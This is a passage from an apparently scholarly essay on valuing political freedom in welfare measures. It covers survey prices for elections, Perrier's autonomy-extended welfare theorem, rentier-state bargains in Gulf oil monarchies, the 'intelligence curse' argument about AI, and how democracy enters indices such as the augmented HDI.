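Survey prices can also overlap with other parts of a model. If respondents want elections partly because they expect dictators to impoverish or kill them, their price includes losses that the terms for consumption and survival already cover. For a future where consumption and survival are secure, the economist should use a lower price. The 2026 surveys suggest that fear for personal safety is not the main part of the price, at least in the United States, where the price stayed high after Adserà and colleagues described safety separately.

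Concern for other people creates a third overlap. Imagine a village of 100 people in which each would pay $100 for her own vote and $1 for each neighbour's. Each would pay $199 for everyone to have a vote, which adds up to $19,900, although the villagers value their own votes at only $10,000 in total. Whether the other $9,900 should count depends on why people care about their neighbours. If they only want their neighbours to have what those neighbours value, adding up the stated prices counts the same benefit more than once.

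### When the regime shapes the price

There are several possible explanations for the low price Chinese respondents put on elections. They may have adapted to a system without national elections, or they may credit that system with rapid growth. Some may have been afraid to answer frankly. Others may have thought it over and want something different from what Americans want. Adserà and colleagues find that a respondent's country accounts for more than half of the explained variation in how much individuals value elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. This doesn't show whether political systems produce the preferences or the other way round.

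If systems do shape preferences, measuring welfare at local prices credits a regime for preferences it helped create. Suppose a country abolishes elections when its citizens value them at twice average income, and two generations later their grandchildren value them at a quarter of average income. The change was a disaster at the first price and a minor loss, soon covered by growth, at the second. A welfarist who always uses the preferences of the people now living has to accept both assessments of the same event.

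A common remedy is to count only the preferences that people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. This rule is sensible, but it requires a standard for how people ought to form their preferences, and an economist can't get that standard from the preferences themselves. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sets a similar condition. Autonomy can enter welfare as one more thing that people want if their preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But autonomy is also a condition for forming preferences worth satisfying, and an AI that can engineer what people want may remove that condition.

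### Sensible choices that remove everyone's control

Prices can fail to reflect what people value even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Suppose a million people each decide whether to let an AI run their affairs, from their savings to their votes. Delegating saves each of them $2,000 a year. Each would pay $10,000 a year to live in a society that people still run, and each person who delegates reduces human control of that society by one millionth. A person who delegates therefore gains $2,000 and loses one cent's worth of control, while everybody else together loses almost $10,000 worth. So everybody delegates and ends up $8,000 a year worse off.

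More generally, if each of N people gains b from delegating and values society's control at k, each person benefits from delegating when b is greater than k/N. But if everyone delegates, they are all worse off when b is less than k. In a large population, k/N is close to zero, so both conditions hold for almost any b smaller than k.

These people's choices to delegate show only that each valued the tiny share of control they gave up at less than $2,000. An economist who took that as the value they placed on control as a whole would be badly wrong. Economists call the effect of each person's choice on others an externality, and a welfarist can easily count it. The example is therefore evidence against inferring the value of control from individual choices, but not against welfarism itself. Conjoint surveys avoid the mistake because their questions are about elections for a whole society.

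Economists who price each freedom separately and add up the prices can underestimate the total loss, because the value of one freedom can depend on others. Ferrer and colleagues' respondents put a low price on the freedom to demonstrate and valued elections at more than a year's income. But an election is worth less if the opposition can't organize, the press can't report and the courts can't enforce the result. People might sell each of these freedoms separately for a modest sum and find that elections no longer gave them any control.

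### Perrier's theorem

Perrier's paper asks when markets could be trusted to handle such losses. It starts from the first welfare theorem, a standard result in economics. Under certain conditions, among them that everything people care about has a price, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. Perrier replaces utility from goods alone with

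W(x, r, s),

where x is a person's goods, r is her autonomy rights, and s is the state of society's institutions, including the rules on delegation, manipulation and liability. People can buy and sell some rights. Society assigns others to particular people or protects them through its institutions, and both kinds stay fixed. A market in which someone can pay extra for a human to review her case has priced one right, for example, while a vote that nobody may sell is an assigned one.

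The market outcome is efficient in this wider sense if seven conditions hold:

- Society settles whose welfare counts, including that of any AI systems, before trading begins.
- Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or institutional protection.
- An AI that chooses for someone shares that person's aims, or else the price system charges for the difference in a way that leads the AI to choose what she would have wanted.
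- Nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preferences without paying for it or coming under regulation.
- Prices or institutions cover the origin, quality, liability and alignment of whatever people exchange.
- Nobody can influence prices, and each person picks the best bundle of goods and rights that she can afford.
- Welfare varies continuously, and everybody would always gain from some small change in the things that have prices.

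The proof is the classical one with a longer list of goods. Suppose some feasible rearrangement made one person better off and nobody worse off. Her new bundle must be one she could not afford, since otherwise she would have chosen it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. The rearrangement would then cost more in total than the market outcome, but no feasible arrangement can cost more than the market outcome at market prices.

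The proof is familiar, so the interesting question is which of its conditions AI might break. In one of Perrier's examples, a company sells a cheap service and uses it to change what its customers want. The market clears, but the fourth condition fails, so nobody can infer from the market outcome that people are well off. Perrier calls an unpriced effect like this an autonomy externality. The definition is broad enough to cover the million people who delegate, although Perrier develops it mainly for manipulation.

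Perrier also gives a limit on the harm from an imperfect AI delegate. Under some technical conditions, if the delegate's aims differ from the person's welfare by at most 0.1 units for every choice she could afford, she loses at most 0.2 units by letting it choose. The limit applies to one person's budget and assumes society's institutions stay fixed, so it doesn't cover what happens when everybody delegates.

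The theorem holds three things fixed: whose welfare counts, which rights society has assigned or protected, and the state of its institutions, s. It therefore compares only allocations of goods and tradable rights within one political system. A country with a permanent AI ruler could meet all seven conditions, and its markets would be efficient given that ruler. Perrier acknowledges that an efficient outcome under one set of institutions may be worse for everybody than an outcome under another. The theorem can't identify such cases because it holds s fixed, and most of what people lose under comfortable disempowerment comes from a change in s.

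Perrier mentions a possible extension in which each person pays her own price for the shared institutions, set so that everybody asks for the same ones. Economists have long known that such schemes give people a reason to understate how much they value a public good, because those who say they value it less pay less. In the delegation example, each person would have to admit to valuing human control at $10,000 when she could claim indifference and pay nothing.

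### People who aren't born yet

Future generations can't take part in such a scheme, or in any market or survey today, yet a locked-in regime would affect them most. A welfarist can add their utilities to the total, but the discount rate determines how much this matters. Suppose that losing control costs each person one unit of utility a year, that the population stays constant, and that everybody alive today lives another 40 years. People now living would bear a third of the total discounted loss at a rate of 1 per cent, and 70 per cent of it at a rate of 3 per cent. An economist who used only living people's self-interested valuations would miss the rest.

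Living people may care about their descendants and so state a higher price, but they can only guess what those descendants will want. If today's people lock in a government that shapes what its citizens want, later generations may place no value on control, and adding their utilities to the total will not change the result. Later generations may value control as highly as Americans now do if today's people leave the question open. Kaplow and Shavell's argument does not show which of these futures to choose, because the two populations want different things and some people alive today would object to the lock-in, so there is no option that everybody prefers.

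## Oil states and the exchange of political rights for income

People answering surveys can only imagine giving up elections for more income, but citizens of several oil-exporting monarchies on the Persian Gulf live with something close to that exchange. They get free services, well-paid state jobs and help with housing, but have little say in government. Some writers on AI treat oil states as a preview of what could happen once governments no longer need their people's work.

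### The rentier state

Economists use "rent" for income that comes from owning a scarce resource rather than from working or taking risks. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hussein Mahdavy described a "rentier state" as one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, adds that the rents go mainly to the government and that only a few people produce them, while everyone else helps distribute or spend them. In the Arab oil states of his time, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of government revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3 per cent of workers.

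A government funded by taxes needs people to earn money and pay some of it to the state, which gives them bargaining power. Selling oil to foreigners can free a government from having to bargain with its citizens. Beblawi describes such a government's budget as a promise to spend, for which citizens owe almost nothing in return, and thinks that citizens who pay virtually no tax demand much less political participation.

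In the early 1950s, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began to share the oil money by buying land from leading families at prices largely unrelated to its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Gulf governments also provided free or cheap schooling and health care, and gave a state job to most citizens who wanted one. Foreigners could practise many trades only under a local sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds. Kuwaiti citizenship certificates carried the right to buy new shares, and some citizens sold that right during a stock-market boom.

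### A model of the bargain

Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, turned the exchange into a game between a ruler and his citizens. The ruler has rents R and decides how much to pass on, S. He also chooses a policy x, which can lie anywhere between his favourite and theirs. The closer it is to theirs, the more political influence they have. His utility is

u_d(R − S) + v_d(x),

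and each of the N citizens gets

u_c(S/N) + v_c(x).

The u terms are utility from money and the v terms are utility from policy. If the citizens revolt, they succeed with probability p, take all the rents and set their favourite policy, which is worth 1 to them. If they fail, they get no transfers and the ruler's favourite policy, x_d. To prevent a revolt, he has to offer them at least as much as they would expect from one:

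u_c(S/N) + v_c(x) ≥ p × [u_c(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p) × v_c(x_d).

The ruler picks the combination of money and influence that meets this condition and leaves him best off. As an invented example, suppose that there is one citizen and that utility from money is the square root of the amount. Policy, x, runs from 0 (the ruler's favourite) to 1 (the citizen's), and each side's utility from policy rises linearly as x moves toward its favourite.

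| Rents | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Transfers | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When rents fall from 4 to 1, the ruler pays less and concedes more influence. He pays little and concedes no influence if a revolt will probably fail.

Transfers are therefore a poor guide to how much people value their political rights. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the citizen accepts a transfer of 0.36, which gives him 0.6 units of utility, although full political influence would be worth 1 unit. He accepts because he would probably lose a fight, so the size of the transfer reflects his weakness rather than the value of his rights.

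In the general model, higher rents always raise transfers, but they can raise or lower political influence, because rebels also gain more by seizing a richer state. Having more citizens lowers transfers, since the money has to cover more people. A better chance of revolt raises both transfers and influence.

Desai and colleagues tested these predictions on up to 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. They used non-tax revenue as a proxy for rents, welfare spending per head for transfers, and an expert rating of democracy for political influence. As the bargain implies, governments with more non-tax revenue spent more on welfare and allowed fewer political rights. They estimate that doubling non-tax revenue goes with about 15 per cent more welfare spending, but with a democracy rating only about a hundredth of the scale lower.

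Some results don't fit the idea that rulers trade welfare for political rights. Unstable regimes spent less on welfare, not more, perhaps because conflict had destroyed the revenue they needed. The bargain also tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships. Once Desai and colleagues controlled for rents, income and the other factors, states with more political rights in one year spent more on welfare in the next. Across all countries, full democracies spent the most by a wide margin. So people don't generally have to give up political rights to get generous welfare, even if some rulers offer it in place of rights.

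### Does oil prevent democracy?

The theory started with the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so researchers had little to compare. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, therefore studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exporters were markedly more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and outside it. Exporters of other minerals were also more authoritarian, but exporters of farm products were not.

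Ross found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments use low taxes and patronage to reduce demands for accountability. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil-based growth may not bring the social changes, such as wider education and new kinds of work, that usually support democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states may differ from other states for reasons unrelated to oil. A badly governed country, for example, may fail to develop other industries and so end up both dependent on oil and undemocratic. To avoid this problem, they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 8 became less democratic as resource income rose, 19 became more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

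In their reply, *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, which means much of the long record covers years with hardly any oil production. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often, and five times as often when only countries with at least $500 of oil per person counted as producers.

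Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country comparison had no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized much more.

This is persuasive about the timing, because oil should matter politically only when governments receive the money. The estimated effects within countries are modest, though, and depend on the year of the break. An extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low, because the averages include democracies, where oil seems to have no such effect.

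The pattern also has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratize than those without it. Dunning argues that this is because oil money gives the rich less reason to fear that voters will tax them. Together, the studies suggest that oil income has helped many autocrats survive since about 1980, but they provide much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

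### The Gulf monarchies since 2011

The first three columns of figures in the next table are United Nations estimates for 2023. The Human Development Index (HDI) combines income, schooling and life expectancy. In the last column, Freedom House, an American organization, rates political rights and civil liberties for 2024 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Country | Income per head, adjusted for prices | Life expectancy | HDI | Freedom rating |
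|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Over $100,000 | 82 | 0.886 | 25 |
| UAE | About $70,000 | 83 | 0.940 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | About $50,000 | 79 | 0.900 | 9 |
| United States | About $75,000 | 79 | 0.938 | 84 |
| Norway | Over $100,000 | 83 | 0.970 | 99 |

On the HDI, the UAE is level with the United States. Their freedom ratings are 66 points apart.

The uprisings that spread through Arab countries in early 2011 gave the Gulf rulers a reason to offer their citizens more. Within weeks, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending, which included 500,000 homes, unemployment benefits and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry. Qatar had seen no large protests, but it raised the basic pay of citizens in civilian state jobs by 60 per cent and that of military officers by 120 per cent. Oman, which has less oil money, promised 50,000 state jobs and gave its partly elected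 council some power over legislation. Oman's combination of jobs and political concessions is roughly what the bargaining model predicts when revolt becomes more likely and rents are limited.

The rulers also used force. In the UAE, 133 people petitioned for a fully elected parliament with real powers, and the authorities arrested five activists a month later. In 2013, a court convicted 69 government critics in a mass trial. Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain in March 2011 to support its monarchy against much larger protests.

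A consumption-based measure would count the Saudi homes and the Qatari pay rises in full, but not the petitioners' failure to get a say in government.

How much this omission matters depends on whose preferences an economist uses. In the survey by Adserà and colleagues, Americans needed a rise of about twice the average income before they would accept a society without elections. Average income in the UAE is slightly below the American average, so by that standard it falls far short of making up for the loss. Emirati citizens might accept a much smaller rise, and they receive more than the average resident.

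In 2021 Qatar held its first election for two-thirds of the seats in its legislative council, under rules that excluded citizens whose families had settled there after 1930. Members of a large tribe protested against the exclusion. In a 2024 referendum, about 90 per cent of voters approved changes that ended these elections. Voters may have sincerely preferred unity to a divisive contest. But criticizing the emir is a crime in Qatar, so a vote for his proposal is weak evidence of what people want.

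### Citizens and migrants

Most people in Qatar and the UAE are excluded from this exchange of political rights for income because they are not citizens. Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population in each country, compared with 58 per cent in Saudi Arabia at the 2022 census.

National averages in oil states combine two very different groups, citizens and migrant workers. Since 2021, Qatar's minimum wage has been 1,000 riyals a month, or about $3,300 a year, plus food and lodging, in a country with an average income of over $100,000. If each citizen consumed 10 units and each migrant 1, and there were nine migrants for every citizen, average consumption would be 1.9 units, an amount that nobody consumes. An index like Jones and Klenow's, which allows for inequality, would give 1.26 with log utility. That is much closer to a migrant's consumption, but the index still does not measure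 either group's political rights.

Life expectancy has a similar problem. Many migrants are young men who had to pass a health check before they arrived and who go home when they are old or ill. Their low death rates are therefore a poor guide to how long they will live.

Migrants also lack some control over their private lives. Under the sponsorship system that Beblawi described, a worker's legal status depended on one employer. Qatar no longer requires migrants to get their employer's permission to change jobs, and most can now leave the country without it. Migrants still can't vote, form independent unions or, except in rare cases, become citizens.

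Migrants offer better evidence than citizens in one respect about how people trade political rights for income, because most of them chose to come. A Nepalese builder who moves to Doha accepts no political voice there in return for higher pay. But he keeps his citizenship and vote in Nepal and expects to go home, so he gives up his voice for only a few years. That is much easier to accept than losing it permanently, and for his children too. Debts to recruiters may also make the choice less free than it looks.

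Under the bargaining model, a ruler who can fill most jobs with migrants has good reason to be strict about who becomes a citizen, because transfers go further when fewer people have a claim on them.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI capable of replacing most workers could put every government in the position of an oil state. They see such AI as more like oil than like the steam engine because it takes enormous capital to develop, a few organizations control it, and its owners can earn money without needing many people.

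Their argument starts from two reasons governments and companies look after ordinary people: productive people bring in taxes and profits, and people can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. Governments build schools and courts partly because educated workers and secure businesses pay more tax. If governments drew their revenue from AI companies, these investments would no longer pay. An earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, likewise argues that AI of this kind would reduce society's incentive to care about humans and entrench those who already hold power. The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats AI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

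Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil in these two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

They expect most people to end up unable to support themselves. A consumption-based measure would show that, because consumption would collapse. But it would miss the Gulf version of their scenario, in which the government keeps paying people generously after it no longer needs them.

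Whether resource wealth leads to poverty or comfort therefore matters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) wrongly states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim has some basis in Venezuela, where a university survey in 2021 put about three-quarters of people in extreme poverty after years of economic collapse. It is false of Saudi Arabia, which has an average income of about $50,000 and a life expectancy equal to that of the United States. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world.

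The figures for Oman come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head but where infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010 and most people remained very poor. They argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did, and otherwise tend to keep the money.

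Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI services sold to final customers. The tax would protect public revenue if wages shrank, and could pay for transfers. But it would not make the government depend on its citizens' work again. A state that relied on such a tax might resemble Qatar more than today's democracies, although its citizens would still pay some of the tax as customers.

### How far the comparison holds

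Beblawi defines a rentier state as one that lives on money from abroad, and he argues that rent from within a country can't last without a productive economy to pay it. A country whose AI companies sold to the whole world would fit this definition, but few countries have such companies. The rest would buy AI from abroad, and their governments might have little AI income. Rent also depends on scarcity. If many companies offered equally good AI, competition would push prices towards costs, and most of the gain would go to users instead of to companies or the governments that tax them.

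Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it has plenty of oil and one of the highest freedom ratings in the world. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil, and it saves much of the income in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. This fits Andersen and Ross's view that oil protects existing autocrats but does not generally harm democracies. If the same is true of AI, countries that are democratic when the income from it arrives have a good chance of staying so. But Norway still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources, including taxes on people's work, and Norwegians run its companies, schools and army. Its experience shows that democracy can survive a large resource income, but not whether it can survive when people's work is no longer needed at all.

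People in oil states can also leave, as nearly eight million Venezuelans have in the past decade or so. Leaving puts pressure on a ruler who needs workers, which is probably one reason Qatar loosened its rules for migrants, but it puts little on a ruler who lives on rents and saves money when citizens go. A Qatari who emigrated would also lose most of what the state gives him. If governments everywhere came to depend on AI income, people might have nowhere better to go.

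Falling oil prices can also weaken these bargains. According to Desai and colleagues, scholars broadly agree that economic crises weaken autocrats by leaving them less to hand out. Ross cites research on Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s increased pressure for political representation.

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, the Saudi government cut state employees' allowances, restored them within months, and introduced a 5 per cent sales tax in 2018, which it tripled in 2020. Saudis began to pay tax without gaining an elected parliament. This supports the political scientist John Waterbury, who doubted that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountable government. It also suggests that people cannot rely on a fall in revenue to restore their rights. Income from AI might be steadier than income from oil, because AI does not run out as oil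 does.

Oil has never freed a ruler from needing soldiers, police and clerks, and this may be its most important difference from AI. That need presumably explains why Qatar gave its military officers twice the pay rise it gave its civilian officials, and why so many of the new Saudi jobs were in the interior ministry. If machines took over this work, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the chance of a successful revolt in the bargaining model would fall towards zero, and a self-interested ruler would stop paying transfers however large his rents were.

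If a generous ruler kept paying his citizens, they would be as well off as before but would depend entirely on his goodwill, like the slave with the kindly master in Pettit's example. A consumption-based measure would give the same score before and after they lost the power to force him to pay.

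## Adding democracy and freedom to aggregate welfare indices

A welfare index that included political freedom might fall when citizens lost political power. Several economists and a United Nations agency have built such indices. They had to decide how to measure freedom, how much weight to give it, and whether higher income could make up for its loss.

### A freedom term for Jones and Klenow's formula

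In its simplest form, with log utility and no discounting or growth, the index by Jones and Klenow combines four differences between a country and the United States:

log λ = [(e − e_US) / e_US] × [ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2] (life expectancy)

+ log c − log c_US (consumption)

+ v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US) (leisure)

− (σ² − σ_US²)/2 (inequality).

Here λ is the country's consumption equivalent as a fraction of American consumption, e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the utility of leisure, σ is the spread of consumption, and ū is the constant that sets the value of being alive. The first line multiplies the gap in life expectancy by the value of a year of life in that country, so a shorter life expectancy reduces measured welfare more in countries where life is better.

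In the 2016 journal version, Russia reaches 21 per cent of the American welfare level with 37 per cent of American income, largely because Russians died much younger. South Africa reaches 7 per cent with 16 per cent of the income, because lives there were short and consumption was very unequal. The South African data come from 1993, the year before the first election in which Black citizens could vote, but the formula has no term for voting rights.

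A term for democracy would be easy to add. If living without elections lowers flow utility by φ units, log λ falls by φ × e/e_US. American responses to the survey by Adserà and colleagues imply a φ of about 2.2. With that value, China's score in 2002 drops from 6.3 per cent of the American level to about 0.8 per cent, just below Malawi's 0.9. With the value from Chinese respondents, it drops only to about 5 per cent. Jones and Klenow apply American preferences to every country, so their method would give the lower figure, though probably few Chinese people would think it described their lives.

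Adding a freedom term would still not capture lock-in. In the online appendix, Jones and Klenow explain that the index uses data from a single year and assumes that mortality and leisure at each age stay fixed. So a country under emergency rule for one year would get the same score as a country that had lost its elections permanently.

### The UN's two freedom indices

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) launched the Human Development Index in 1990. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1991* introduced a separate Human Freedom Index, based on a guide by the writer Charles Humana. He had judged which of 40 criteria, such as free elections and freedom from torture, each of 88 countries met. Sweden and Denmark met 38 of them and Iraq met none. Humana's information was from about 1985, so the index rated several Eastern European countries under governments that had since fallen.

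Many developing countries objected to a Western author's choice of criteria, and they had reason to worry about how donors would use the scores. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress* (1991) reported that several donor countries planned to consider political freedom when giving aid.

Critics in rich countries disliked the index for other reasons. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that the index left out economic freedom, such as protection from confiscatory taxes. The foundation also rejected the idea that executing murderers reduces a country's political liberty.

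UNDP tried again the next year. *Political freedom and human development* (1992), a chapter of that year's report, argued that development aims to widen people's choices, and that if people are not free to choose, "the entire process becomes a mockery". For the new Political Freedom Index, experts rated countries on personal security, the rule of law, free expression, political participation and equality of opportunity. This time UNDP did not publish the scores of individual countries, which made the index much less useful for holding governments to account.

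UNDP then dropped the project. Its *Human Development Report 2000* gave technical reasons: both indices rested on judgements instead of countable facts, and readers could not see why a country had received its score or how it could improve. These criticisms of the two indices are fair, but UNDP was rating the UN's own member governments, and their opposition must have made better indices harder to attempt.

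### The augmented index

Independent researchers don't need the approval of governments. Prados de la Escosura (2021), in *Augmented human development in the age of globalization*, added political freedom to health, education and material living standards and took the series back to 1870. Our World in Data's *Augmented Human Development Index* gives the formula as

AHDI = (health × education × liberal democracy × income)^(1/4),

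with each component on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a geometric mean, which limits how far a high score on one component can compensate for a low score on another.

The scaling of the components also matters. A gain in health or education counts for more the closer a country is to the maximum. If the limits for life expectancy were 20 and 85 years, for example, a rise from 35 to 40 years would add 0.03 to the health component, and a rise from 75 to 80 would add 0.17. But the liberal democracy component uses a linear scale, so equal changes in the democracy score change it equally, according to a note on the method by Fundación Rafael del Pino (2020), the Spanish foundation that hosts the data.

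Prados de la Escosura finds large gains in human development since 1870, but much room for improvement. Absolute gaps between countries widened until 1960 and then narrowed, though proportional gaps began to narrow after 1929.

Adding a freedom component can greatly change how countries rank. The United Arab Emirates and the United States have almost identical scores on the Human Development Index, which is a geometric mean of three components. If we add Freedom House's 2024 rating, divided by 100, as a fourth component with equal weight, the United States scores 0.91 and the Emirates 0.62. Ghana, with a development score of 0.63 and a freedom rating of 80, scores 0.67 and overtakes the Emirates, even though its life expectancy is more than 15 years shorter and its average income is about a tenth as high. Anyone who thinks most people would still choose the Emirates has a reason to doubt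 that freedom should get this much weight.

Under the same formula, a low freedom score reduces the level of the index but doesn't prevent it from rising quickly. If health, education and income all double on their scales while freedom stays at 0.1, the index rises by 68 per cent.

In *Is Liberal Democracy Part of Human Development?*, Branko Milanovic praises Leandro Prados de la Escosura's historical work but warns against including democracy in the index. He thinks nobody can measure it, and that agency matters more to human development than a particular form of government. In reply, Prados de la Escosura agrees about agency but keeps the democracy component because taking part in politics is itself part of development, as Sen argued, and because it helps keep people secure.

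### How much freedom income can buy

The choice between a geometric and an arithmetic mean determines whether a rich country's wealth can offset lost freedom in its score. The figures in this table are invented for illustration and use four equally weighted components.

| Income, health and education | Freedom | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
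| 0.9 each | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 each | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 each | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

If an index combines its components with an arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in any other component offsets a one-point loss of freedom, however little freedom is left. With a geometric mean, offsetting each lost point takes a larger gain as freedom falls, and a country that scores zero on freedom scores zero overall, however rich it is.

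We can use UNDP's income scale to express these trade-offs in money. The scale is logarithmic and runs from $100 to $75,000 a year, so a score of 0.9 means about $39,000. Suppose the freedom score of a country at that income level falls by 0.01. Under the arithmetic rule, 7 per cent more income makes up for the loss, whatever the freedom score was before. Under the geometric rule, the country needs 37 per cent more income if its freedom score started at 0.2, but only 7 per cent more if it started at 0.9.

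The geometric mean therefore penalizes the loss of a country's last freedoms much more than it penalizes a free country's first losses. A country might score 0.9 for freedom and 0.7 for each of the other three components. If its freedom score halves, the other components have to rise to 0.88 to keep the geometric mean constant, or to 0.85 to keep the arithmetic mean constant. A technology that made people richer, healthier and better educated could produce either increase.

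The economist Martin Ravallion objects that such formulas contain trade-offs that their designers neither state nor defend. In a 2012 article, "Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index", he examined UNDP's 2010 switch to a geometric mean. He calculated that the new formula valued an extra year of life expectancy at about 51 cents of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

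Freedom would have the same problem. Suppose two countries each raise their freedom score from 0.2 to 0.21. With UNDP's income scale and a geometric mean, the gain would offset an income cut of about $12,800 per head in a country with an income of $50,000 per head, but only about $270 in a country with $2,000. Richer people may well be willing to give up more income for freedom. But this ratio is a by-product of the formula, and a designer who intended to value a poor person's freedom at about a fiftieth of a rich person's ought to argue for it.

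Ravallion's objection doesn't rule out an index that includes freedom. Leaving freedom out also implies a trade-off, in which even the smallest increase in income outweighs the loss of every political right.

### Weights from stated choices

Equal weights are arbitrary, so an index designer could ask people what they value most. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012, later published in the *American Economic Review*) tested a way to do this with about 4,600 Americans.

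Benjamin and his co-authors were responding to governments that had begun to measure well-being with a handful of questions. The British statistics office, for example, asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and whether what they do feels worthwhile. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), Benjamin and his co-authors doubt that any small set of questions is enough.

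For their alternative, Benjamin and colleagues compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics. Respondents then chose between pairs of options that would change several aspects by different amounts. From these choices, the researchers estimated each aspect's relative marginal utility, meaning how much a small improvement in it adds to an option's appeal. To build an index for one person, a statistician would multiply the change in each aspect of that person's well-being by its marginal utility and add the results.

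Happiness and life satisfaction had high marginal utilities, but so did family, health, security, values and freedoms. Among respondents who chose between options for their own lives, the freedom to choose among many possibilities ranked high. Among those who imagined voting on national policies, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power ranked at or near the top, and free speech and political participation also ranked well. People seem to care more about political freedom when asked about their country than when asked about their own lives, which is a reason not to estimate its value from private choices alone.

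These weights apply to small changes in the lives of Americans who already had most of these freedoms, so they don't measure how much worse off people would be if they lost them all. The items also overlap, since someone who chooses "freedom from abuse of power" may partly want security, which is listed separately.

A government that used the method would also have to ask people how much freedom they have. People who had adapted to having little might rate their freedom highly, and then even a large weight on freedom would not lower the country's score.

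### How experts rate freedom

The best-known measures of freedom therefore rely on experts rather than the population's own ratings. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, supplies the democracy scores in the augmented index. It recruits thousands of country experts and usually asks at least five to answer each question that requires judgement, such as how far the government censors the media. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how each one uses the scale and how reliable they are. To make scores comparable across countries, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and many rate short descriptions of imaginary ones. It publishes its scores with margins of error.

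V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has two parts, as Fundación Rafael del Pino (2023) describes. The electoral part covers clean elections, the right to vote, and freedom of association and expression. The liberal part covers individual liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. V-Dem combines them as

LDI = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E × L,

where L is the liberal score and E is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585. Because of the last term, strong courts add less to the score of a country that has poor elections.

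Freedom House, whose ratings appeared in the comparison with Ghana, uses a simpler method. Its analysts award up to 4 points on each of 10 questions about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. They start from the previous year's score and usually change it only when an event justifies it, though they occasionally record gradual change. Staff and outside advisers then review the proposed scores. The survey for 1990–91 drew on information from human rights groups, journalists and activists.

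In "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned expert-based indices that showed democracy declining around the world over the previous decade. They looked instead at facts that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline. One possible explanation is that experts had become more pessimistic, perhaps because the news so often covered threats to democracy.

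A group of V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators cover only part of democracy and can miss subtle erosion. For example, a leader who takes over the courts and television stations may keep winning elections that look competitive. The researchers also found little evidence that growing pessimism among the experts had produced the trend. Little and Meng did not claim to have proved bias, and accepted that some countries had become less democratic. The dispute is therefore mostly about the world average, and small changes in that average deserve some caution.

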